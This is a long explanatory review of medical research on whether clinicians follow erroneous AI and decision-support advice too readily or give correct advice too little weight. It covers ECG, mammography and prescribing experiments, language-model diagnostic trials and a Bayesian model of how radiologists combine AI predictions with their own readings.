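# Do Clinicians Rely on AI Too Much or Too Little? The Medical Evidence

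## What over-reliance and under-use mean, and what the 2012 review found

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician advice on a particular patient. The advice may be a suggested diagnosis, a drug and its dose, a printed interpretation of a heart tracing, or a mark on an X-ray beside a possible tumour. Older systems applied rules written by experts, while many current ones are AI models trained on many past cases. The clinician usually makes the final decision, so the benefit to patients depends on how clinicians use the advice as well as on its accuracy. Researchers have found that clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes give too little weight to advice that is better than their own judgment.

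### One patient, four outcomes

A 23-year-old man sees his general practitioner (GP) with a red, swollen elbow and a mild fever, six weeks after a fall. Fluid from the swelling has a very high white blood cell count. He has an infection and needs the antibiotic flucloxacillin. The GP's software may recommend flucloxacillin or wrongly recommend only ibuprofen, a painkiller. The GP may follow the recommendation or reject it.

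| | GP follows the advice | GP rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The patient gets the antibiotic | Under-use |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | The software's mistake does no harm |

A GP who prescribes ibuprofen because the software recommended it makes a commission error. Now suppose the man is allergic to penicillin, the family of drugs that includes flucloxacillin, and the software, which normally warns about allergies, shows no warning. A GP who would have checked the record without the software, but now doesn't and so misses the allergy, makes an omission error.

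In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a complacent user. They had studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and found that it led some readers into errors even though readers reported mistrusting it. One explanation they offer is that false marks take time and attention to dismiss, which leaves less of both for searching the rest of the image, so a reader could miss a cancer without having trusted the software. The term is safest when it describes only the error and not the clinician's state of mind.

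The table also shows why study design matters. If researchers show clinicians only wrong advice, a clinician who ignores the software completely gets a perfect score, even though in practice that clinician would reject every correct recommendation. To detect under-use, researchers also have to show correct advice and count how often clinicians who began with a wrong answer fail to take it.

### Three ways to measure reliance

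In one method, researchers give some clinicians a case with wrong advice and others the same case with no advice, then compare their errors. Some of the unaided clinicians will get the case wrong anyway, so the effect of the advice is the difference in error rates between the groups.

Another method counts negative consultations, in which a clinician answers correctly, sees the advice and then changes to an incorrect answer. This shows which individual decisions changed. It usually lacks a comparison group, though, and some people who take a second look at a hard case will abandon a correct answer even without advice.

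Economists use a stricter method, borrowed from research on probability judgments. They compare the weight a person gives to advice with the weight that correct reasoning requires. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% and the AI puts it at 80%. Given how accurate each is and how much their information overlaps, the correct combined estimate might be 65%. A radiologist who moves only to 45% has given the AI too little weight, and one who moves to 75% has given it too much, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. The method requires probability estimates for many cases and a model of how people update their beliefs.

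"Automation bias" has two different meanings in this literature. Most medical papers use it for the errors that follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, defines it as a tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use it for giving the AI's information too much weight relative to one's own, and call giving it too little weight "automation neglect". *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another economics experiment, also uses the term "automation neglect".

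The same clinician can show both automation bias in the medical sense and automation neglect in the economic sense. Anyone who gives advice any weight, even a perfect reasoner, will sometimes make mistakes by following it. A rise in errors after wrong advice therefore shows that the advice influences clinicians, but not that they would do better to give it less weight.

### The review and its meta-analysis

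Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of automation bias in 2012. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), gives the review's methods and data in detail. Goddard screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, all from 1993 to 2009. About 30 concerned healthcare and about 26 aviation, where research on automation bias began. The medical software consisted of older programs that interpret heart tracings, mark up mammograms or list possible diagnoses. Goddard searched for terms such as "over-reliance" and "complacency", so the review cannot show how common under-use is. She noted that medical researchers had deliberately studied clinicians' failure to use such systems far more than their over-reliance on them.

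The 2012 review pooled four healthcare studies that were similar enough to combine. Each compared decisions made with erroneous computer output against decisions made without it. Three of them (Hillson, Tsai and Southern) tested doctors' readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. The fourth (Sowan) asked nurses to find errors in orders for children's drug infusions, some computer-generated and some handwritten.

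| Study | Wrong with erroneous output | Wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hillson 1995 (ECGs) | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai 2003 (ECGs) | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Sowan 2006 (infusion orders) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Southern 2009 (ECGs) | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

Erroneous advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95% interval 1.11 to 1.44). In absolute terms, the error rate rose by 12 percentage points, or about one extra wrong decision for every eight or nine pieces of erroneous advice.

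The 42% who erred with no advice deserve as much attention as the 26% figure. The tasks were hard, and roughly three-quarters of the errors in the advised group would probably have happened anyway. Clinicians who are wrong this often have a lot to gain from good advice, but a comparison confined to bad advice doesn't measure that gain. The 26% figure also doesn't measure the effect of installing a system, because it applies only when the advice is wrong, and Goddard found that studies rarely stated how often that was.

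The 834 decisions are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many came from the same doctors. Tsai's 360 decisions came from 30 physicians. Southern's trial, *The Effect of Erroneous Computer Interpretation of ECGs on Resident Decision Making* (2009), had 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) but contributed 210 decisions, apparently because Goddard counted each resident's reading of the tracing and choice of treatment separately. Decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar, so the confidence interval may be narrower than it should be.

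Southern's trial is still the most instructive of the four. All the residents saw the same ECG, and some also saw a false computer report of acute ischemia, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The false report had no clear effect on how they read the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, against 10% of the others. A study that recorded only their diagnoses would have missed most of the harm. Even among residents who had themselves read the ECG as showing ischemia, 54% of those who saw the report recommended the procedure, against 25% of those who didn't. Perhaps the report made them surer of a diagnosis they had already reached.

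Doctors make the same kind of mistake in ordinary practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 primary care patients in a Swedish region in whom ECG software had diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Primary care physicians failed to correct the error in 36 cases, and 12 patients received inappropriate anticoagulant drugs as a result. The study had no comparison group of physicians working without the software, so it can't show how many of the 36 they would have misread on their own.

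### Answers that got worse and answers that got better

Four other studies in the review counted negative consultations, which made up 6% to 11% of cases. Friedman found 6% and Berner 8% in tests of diagnostic software. Westbrook found 7% and McKibbon 11%, but their clinicians looked up answers to clinical questions in electronic information sources rather than receiving advice on a patient.

These studies, unlike the pooled ones, could also measure improvement. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, recruited 216 faculty physicians, residents and final-year medical students. Each worked through nine difficult cases, first alone and then with one of two diagnostic programs, and listed possible diagnoses both times. After the consultation, participants added the correct diagnosis to their list in 232 cases (12.0%)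 and dropped it in 117 (6.0%). The share of lists with the correct diagnosis rose from 39.5% to 45.4%. Westbrook's clinicians went from 29% correct to 50%, even though 7% of their answers got worse.

The ratio of two gains for every loss depends heavily on how often the clinicians started with the correct diagnosis. Friedman's participants lacked it in about 60% of cases, so they had more room to improve than to get worse. They lost the correct diagnosis in 117 of the 764 cases where they began with it (15%) and gained it in 20% of the cases where they began without it. On easier cases, where most first answers are correct, the same two rates would produce a net loss.

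### Causes and remedies

The review's evidence on experience is mixed. People new to a task were more prone to follow wrong advice, but they also improved most with the software overall. Friedman and colleagues likewise found the largest gains among students. Familiarity with a system could make over-reliance worse, since users in one study monitored it less closely as they got used to it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. A later mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, discussed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, similarly found that experience reduced the influence of wrong advice but did not eliminate it.

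Trust was possibly the strongest factor Goddard found. People who trusted a system followed it more, and people who were confident in their own judgment followed it less. Dreiseitl found that physicians accepted a program's advice more readily when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. This is often sensible, because a second opinion is most useful to someone in doubt, but not when confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

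Several studies suggested that heavy workload and time pressure make people more likely to accept the computer's answer. But Xu found that participants performed better on harder trials, perhaps because they inspected the data more closely.

The remedies have a mixed record as well. Two studies found that holding people accountable for their decisions made them more vigilant. In a third, imposed accountability made no difference, although people who already felt accountable made fewer errors. Training reduced commission errors in one study and had no effect in another. Berner found that clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was prominent on the screen. Other researchers got better results by explaining how a system reasons, or by giving information about the situation instead of a command.

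Many of these results come from cockpits and laboratories. A fall in errors after wrong advice is also weak evidence that a remedy works, because making people ignore all advice would have the same effect. McGuirl's approach looks more promising because it gives users some means of telling good advice from bad. He showed them an updated confidence level with each piece of advice, and their reliance became more appropriate.

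### Goddard's experiment with general practitioners

Because so few medical studies had set out to measure automation bias, Goddard ran one. The man with the infected elbow comes from that study. Twenty-six British GPs each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients, saw advice from a simulated system, and could then change their prescriptions. The advice was correct for 14 of the patients and wrong for the other six, who were chosen at random.

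The GPs' prescriptions were correct in 50.4% of the 520 cases before the advice and in 58.3% after it. They changed 68 decisions (13.1%) from wrong to right and 27 (5.2%) from right to wrong. The 5.2% makes the danger look small because its denominator includes the cases with correct advice. The 27 decisions are 17% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. Less experienced GPs, and those who trusted the simulator, changed their answers more often, but 27 errors were too few to firmly establish any cause of over-reliance.

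Goddard's experiment was designed to find over-reliance, but it seems to have recorded a good deal of under-use as well. Because Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random, a rough calculation can compare the two errors. The GPs began with a wrong answer in 258 cases, and about 180 of those should have come with correct advice. If all 68 improvements followed correct advice, then in more than 100 cases a GP who was wrong saw a correct recommendation and still finished with a wrong prescription. The GPs began with a correct answer in about 80 of the cases with wrong advice, and abandoned it in 27.

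The two rates are also close. The GPs corrected a little over a third of their wrong answers after correct advice, and abandoned about a third of their correct answers after wrong advice. That agrees with Goddard's own test, in which they were no better than chance at telling good advice from bad. They improved because Goddard had set the simulator to be right 70% of the time. The test also imposed artificial limits. The GPs could not return to the advice once they had moved on, and some people who piloted the test said they felt the urge to check a reference book.

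## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

Goddard's GPs could not tell good advice from bad, but they were generalists using an unfamiliar simulator. Radiologists who read mammograms do one narrow task many times a day, so they ought to be harder to mislead.

### Wrong ratings for mammograms

Radiologists rate mammograms using the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means a normal mammogram and category 2 means a harmless finding. After either, the woman returns to routine screening. Category 3 means a finding that is probably harmless, with at most a 2% chance of cancer, and usually leads to another scan after about six months. Categories 4 and 5 mean suspicious and highly suspicious findings, and normally lead to a biopsy. Category 0 means that the radiologist needs more images, and category 6 means that a biopsy has already confirmed cancer.

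In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
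|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists' results are consistent with following about 80% of suggestions, right or wrong. Doing so would make 80% of their ratings correct after right suggestions and at most 20% correct after wrong ones. The very experienced radiologists did about as well after right suggestions but followed far fewer of the wrong ones, so they seem to have had some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

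The table also shows under-use. When the suggested category was correct, radiologists in all three groups still chose a different one about a fifth of the time. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70% on the last 40 mammograms. Based on the percentages in the table, the inexperienced group scored roughly 62% and the very experienced group roughly 71%.

We can't tell how much of the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% is due to wrong suggestions, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions raised that by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated 75% correctly, wrong suggestions caused nearly all of the fall. Each radiologist also saw right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may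 have been harder or easier than the others.

It matters less that the AI was fake, since reliance depends on what the radiologists believed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. Invented errors may still differ from real ones. A real AI probably makes most of its mistakes on difficult images, where the radiologist is also in doubt, while a researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy image.

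The 30% error rate in the last 40 suggestions is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. This raises the number of mistakes in the experiment, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the response to each wrong suggestion, because frequent errors should make people warier. We can safely conclude that wrong suggestions make radiologists at every level more likely to give wrong ratings, and that experience reduces this effect. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a screening clinic.

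A smaller experiment on brain scans also tested readers without AI, which Dratsch's did not. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, once with AI marks and once without. Some marks pointed to harmless features. On those scans, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The numbers are small, but the inexperienced readers clearly did worse with wrong marks than without any.

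### Cancers that the AI did not mark

An AI can also mislead a reader by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial product that marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. The researchers had deliberately included many of Lunit's mistakes. It had missed 14 cancers and put false marks on 14 mammograms of healthy women.

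With the AI, median sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%, so a typical reader found five or six of them instead of ten. This is stronger evidence of harm than Dratsch's, because the errors came from a real product and the same people also read the same images unaided. However, all the readers did the unaided round first, so any other change in how they worked between the rounds would look like an effect of the AI.

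Surprisingly, readers correctly cleared more of the falsely marked healthy cases with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). The product displayed every area that scored 10 or more, so many false marks may have carried low scores, which could reassure a reader who was already worried about the same spot. One normal mammogram, reproduced in AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, had marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged it as suspicious without the AI, and two did so with it. Alternatively, readers may have become less willing to recall women in the second round, in which case they would have cleared more healthy women and missed more cancers.

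Cameras also tracked the readers' eyes. In cases where the AI missed the cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, down from 0.47 unaided. Taib and colleagues, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), interpret this as reduced search effort. But this rate covers the whole case, so it doesn't show that readers looked less at the tumours. It also fell by only 6%, while readers missed almost half the cancers they had found unaided. Some readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

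The readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is odd, because an unmarked cancer and an unmarked healthy breast look equally clear to someone relying on the AI. The set contained only six healthy cases that the AI had correctly left unmarked, probably too few to reveal a change.

### Why clinicians check less

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), an older experiment, shows more directly how software can replace a clinician's own checking. The researchers gave 120 Australian medical students nine tasks in a simulated hospital prescribing system. In each task, one of the requested prescriptions would have put the patient at risk. In three tasks, alert software warned about it. In three others, the software missed it and raised a false alarm about a safe medicine. The remaining three had no alert software. Students could open a standard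 drug reference at any time, and the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check.

| Share of tasks in which students | No software | Correct software | Incorrect software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The top row is the most relevant to whether students checked prescriptions themselves. Students using the incorrect software had the same patient history and drug reference as students with no software, and neither group saw a warning beside the dangerous prescription. Those with the incorrect software missed it in 78% of tasks, compared with 49% for those without software, presumably because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the prescription was safe. Two features of the design may have widened the gap. Students who had just dealt with the false alarm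 may have thought the problem was solved, and the researchers had specifically advised students without software to look for errors in the drug reference.

Neither interruptions nor longer case descriptions made a clear difference to these errors. When the software was correct, students still overrode its warning in 8% of tasks, often because the patient had a condition that the medicine treats or was already taking it.

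Lyell and colleagues did not report how often the students opened the drug reference. They relied instead on research outside medicine, which found that people who check less follow more wrong advice. Some people in that research looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". The mammogram readers, whose eye movements changed much less than their decisions, may have done the same.

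AI output can also prompt more checking. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a rating after seeing the AI's output said about equally often that the AI had flagged something they had overlooked or that they trusted it more than their first judgment. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

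Lyell and colleagues also cite evidence that people are worse at catching automation's failures when it is very accurate. If so, clinicians might follow rare errors in practice even more readily than participants follow the frequent errors in these experiments. Clauser, a Viennese radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, worries that radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice when a software update makes it worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases.

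### Physicians who could see the results

None of these experiments let clinicians learn from their patients' outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether such feedback would counteract wrong advice from an AI. In two online experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. Labels supposedly from an AI described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

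| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" (0–100) | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" (0–100) | 51 | 47 |
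| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high sensitivity" label, and after 60 patients they still thought it worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Physicians who rated it higher did not follow the labels measurably more, in contrast to Goddard's findings on trust.

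The labels caused the gap of about 20 points between the two groups' effectiveness ratings, because the groups differed in nothing else. But physicians might have believed the useless drug worked even without the labels, since people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway. Vinas and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no group of physicians who saw patients without labels.

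The physicians' choices also limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, so they could see what happened without the drug in only about three. They rated the drug at 70 for this group, close to the percentage who recovered with it, perhaps because they paid little attention to how many would have recovered without it. They treated about 17 "low sensitivity" patients and left 13 untreated, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right.

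Their remaining belief in the labels was also somewhat reasonable. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance could easily hide a real 20-percentage-point difference in recovery. A physician who initially had good reason to trust the AI could sensibly have kept some of that trust. Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and weren't told how the AI worked.

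### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other half were offered unaltered recommendations.

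Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from graded the answers on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. Half the recommendations in the flawed set were sound, so the effect in the other half was probably about twice as large as these average differences.

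The trial shares a weakness with Dratsch's experiment, because it compares bad advice only with good advice. Physicians who never saw ChatGPT's recommendations might have scored 73% or 80%, and without knowing their score we can't tell how much harm the errors did. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that every participant had taken the course. These physicians still followed wrong advice, but the training may have made them follow less of it.

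### Whether explanations help

If clinicians follow wrong advice because they cannot recognise it, explaining how the AI reached its answer might help them spot errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the AI, the drop was 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

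The kind of explanation may be part of the problem. An image of this sort shows where the AI found its evidence but not why that evidence points to a disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that such explanations are approximations computed after the prediction. They can change when the input changes slightly, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which a physician can compare with the patient's symptoms and test results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several explanation formats in radiology and found that physicians caught errors better when the model set out its reasoning. But a fluent explanation can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical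 informatics department, a researcher named Xu describes an experiment in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw its explanation first.

Explanations may mainly help physicians who have already formed their own view and can compare it with the AI's, which would reconcile these findings. This is a reasonable argument for asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But doing so would not protect them completely, since wrong advice still misled the GPs in Goddard's study after they had committed to a prescription.

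### How often advice must be wrong to do net harm

Experiments with planted errors can show that wrong advice causes mistakes, but like the studies Goddard pooled, they can't show whether a system does more harm than good in patient care. That also depends on how often the advice is wrong, which the researchers decide in these experiments, and on how much correct advice helps.

Lyell's experiment allows a rough calculation because it included correct software, incorrect software and no software. Students made about 0.56 mistakes per task with no software, 0.14 with correct software and 1.42 with incorrect software, counting both kinds of mistake. Correct software prevented 0.43 mistakes per task, and incorrect software added 0.86. The software would have to fail in about one task in three before students did better without it. This calculation treats a missed danger and a missing medicine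 as equally harmful, and assumes that students would rely on the software equally at any error rate. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, but the result shows how a system can cause striking errors and still reduce the total number of mistakes.

Studies that use an AI's ordinary output, with no planted errors, find both effects. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* had junior physicians classify deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 33 of 800 readings (4.1%), but their most common error fell from 88 readings to 21. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that 12 breast screening radiologists read mammograms more accurately with a commercial AI than without it. Both that AI and the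 one in Taib's study score suspicious areas of the image, but Taib and colleagues chose a set of 60 cases in which the AI was wrong on 28.

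## An experiment on how much weight radiologists give to AI

Agarwal and colleagues ran a large experiment with radiologists to measure whether clinicians give an AI the right weight, not just how often wrong advice misleads them. They released the first results in 2023 and revised the analysis in August 2026.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw each X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI, called CheXpert, used only the image and gave a probability for each finding on a list. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend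 treatment or follow-up.

The main analysis covers two broad findings. One is airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood. The other is cardiomediastinal abnormality, meaning problems with the heart and the central part of the chest.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients once each, 15 under each condition. Another 33, in Vietnam, read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two groups, 68 radiologists in total, are the most useful for measuring how much weight radiologists give to the AI, because the researchers could compare each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without it.

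The researchers planted no errors. The AI's mistakes were its own, and the radiologists had studied 50 of its predictions beforehand.

The diagnostic standard came from five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, who read every case with its clinical history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%. Medical records could not provide a better standard, because many of these findings have no definitive test and doctors mostly order further tests when an X-ray already looks suspicious.

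### Useful predictions, but no better readings

The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists when both were judged against the five specialists' assessments. Performance was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates scored 0.88. The radiologists evidently had useful information that the AI's predictions did not capture, so they could have beaten the AI by combining its predictions well with their own estimates.

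Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to those predictions, but on average no closer to the diagnostic standard. With only the X-ray, the radiologists were off by 22.6 percentage points. The AI increased this error by 0.3 points, which is well within chance. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced the error by 4.0%.

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on the standard used. When the researchers replaced the five specialists with the pooled opinion of the participants, the AI outperformed only 43% to 48% of participants. The 78% figure therefore measures agreement with five particular experts. The lower result doesn't show that the AI was mediocre, because participants may share habits that help them score well against their own average.

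The average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the AI put the chance of a finding below 20%, radiologists who saw the prediction became more accurate. When it gave an intermediate probability, they became less accurate and made wrong treatment decisions more often. Very few patients had predictions above 80%, so the results for that range are uncertain.

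Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by the radiologists' unaided estimates. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This result should be read with more caution, because the researchers sorted cases by the same readings that they then compared with the aided ones. If a radiologist's unaided reading was unusually good by luck, the aided reading of that patient will tend to be worse even if the AI has no effect. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem.

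Radiologists became less accurate when they saw uncertain AI predictions, which is hard to explain if they were reasoning correctly. Someone who knows how informative an uncertain prediction is can give it little weight, so seeing it should not make them less accurate on average.

### A model of how radiologists combine two opinions

Agarwal and colleagues explain these losses with a model that works in odds. A 40% chance corresponds to odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. The AI's prediction enters as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives that prediction to patients with the finding than to patients without it. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the finding, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. The model is:

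log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A perfect reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1. In this model, automation neglect means that b is smaller than d.

A perfect reasoner also uses the right likelihood ratio. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, so part of the AI's opinion rests on evidence the radiologist has already counted. The right ratio therefore takes patients whose X-rays look equally suspicious to the radiologist, and compares how likely the AI's opinion is in those with the finding and those without it. Signal dependence neglect means using the ratio for patients in general, as if the AI's opinion were independent of the radiologist's.

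The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, with signal dependence neglect. A prediction with a likelihood ratio of 3 would triple the odds at full weight, but with b at 0.26 it raises them by only about a third.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two errors interact. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding. A radiologist puts one patient's chance at 40%, and the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's percentages are accurate, so 30% of patients who get this prediction have the finding. The prediction then raises the odds from 0.176 to 0.429, a likelihood ratio of 2.43, so taken alone it is evidence for the finding.

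But the radiologist has already seen the shadow that probably led to the AI's 30%. Among patients whose X-rays look this suspicious, the AI might usually predict more than 30% for those who have the finding, so a prediction of 30% would be mildly reassuring. Suppose the right ratio is 0.7.

| How the radiologist uses the prediction | Ratio | b | d | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 32% |
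| Gives it too little weight | 0.7 | 0.26 | 1 | 38% |
| Ignores the overlap | 2.43 | 1 | 1 | 62% |
| As in the estimated model | 2.43 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 47% |

A radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough, from 40% to 38% instead of 32%. If that small move changes the treatment decision, the full move would have changed it too. Underweighting alone can therefore waste good advice, but it can't make decisions worse than they would be without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for d = 1. The result does not hold exactly at d = 0.88, because the radiologist then also gives their own reading slightly too little weight.

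Ignoring the overlap is more dangerous because it can move the estimate in the wrong direction. In the example, the estimate should fall to 32% but rises to 47%.

The example also shows that underweighting can limit the damage. If a hospital persuaded this radiologist to trust the AI fully, without explaining the overlap, the estimate would rise from 47% to 62%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes the same point more generally, that people who trust an AI more get more from its new information but also double-count more of the information they already had. It proposes training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

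The harm from double-counting depends on the quality of the AI. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who ignores the overlap has an expected error of 1/(S + A) + 2λA/(S + A)², where S is the precision of what the person already knows, A is the precision of the AI's signal, and λ measures the overlap, with 0 meaning none. Without the AI, the error would be 1/S, so the AI makes the person less accurate when A is smaller than (2λ − 1) × S. If the overlap is 0.9, the AI does harm unless it is at least 80% as precise as the person. CheXpert outperformed most of the radiologists, so by this formula double-counting alone should not have cancelled its benefit. Underweighting the AI probably removed much of the remaining benefit.

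### How good the evidence for the model is

The best evidence for signal dependence neglect comes from cases in which the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. On average, the radiologists raised their estimates in these cases. A perfect reasoner would have lowered them, and so would someone whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight.

Agarwal and colleagues also used the model to sort readings by whether the AI should help or hurt a radiologist who ignores the overlap. The table shows the change in average error, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements.

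| Expected effect of the AI | Share of readings | Observed change | Estimated model | Perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.1% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −20.8 |
| Could help or hurt | 52.4% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Hurts | 22.5% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −8.5 |

The model predicts the direction of the changes correctly in every row but underestimates their size. Some of the gap may again be due to luck in the unaided readings, which the researchers used to sort the cases. Still, the first row matters for the question of under-use because it shows that in a quarter of readings, the AI could have helped a great deal, but radiologists obtained less than half of the available improvement.

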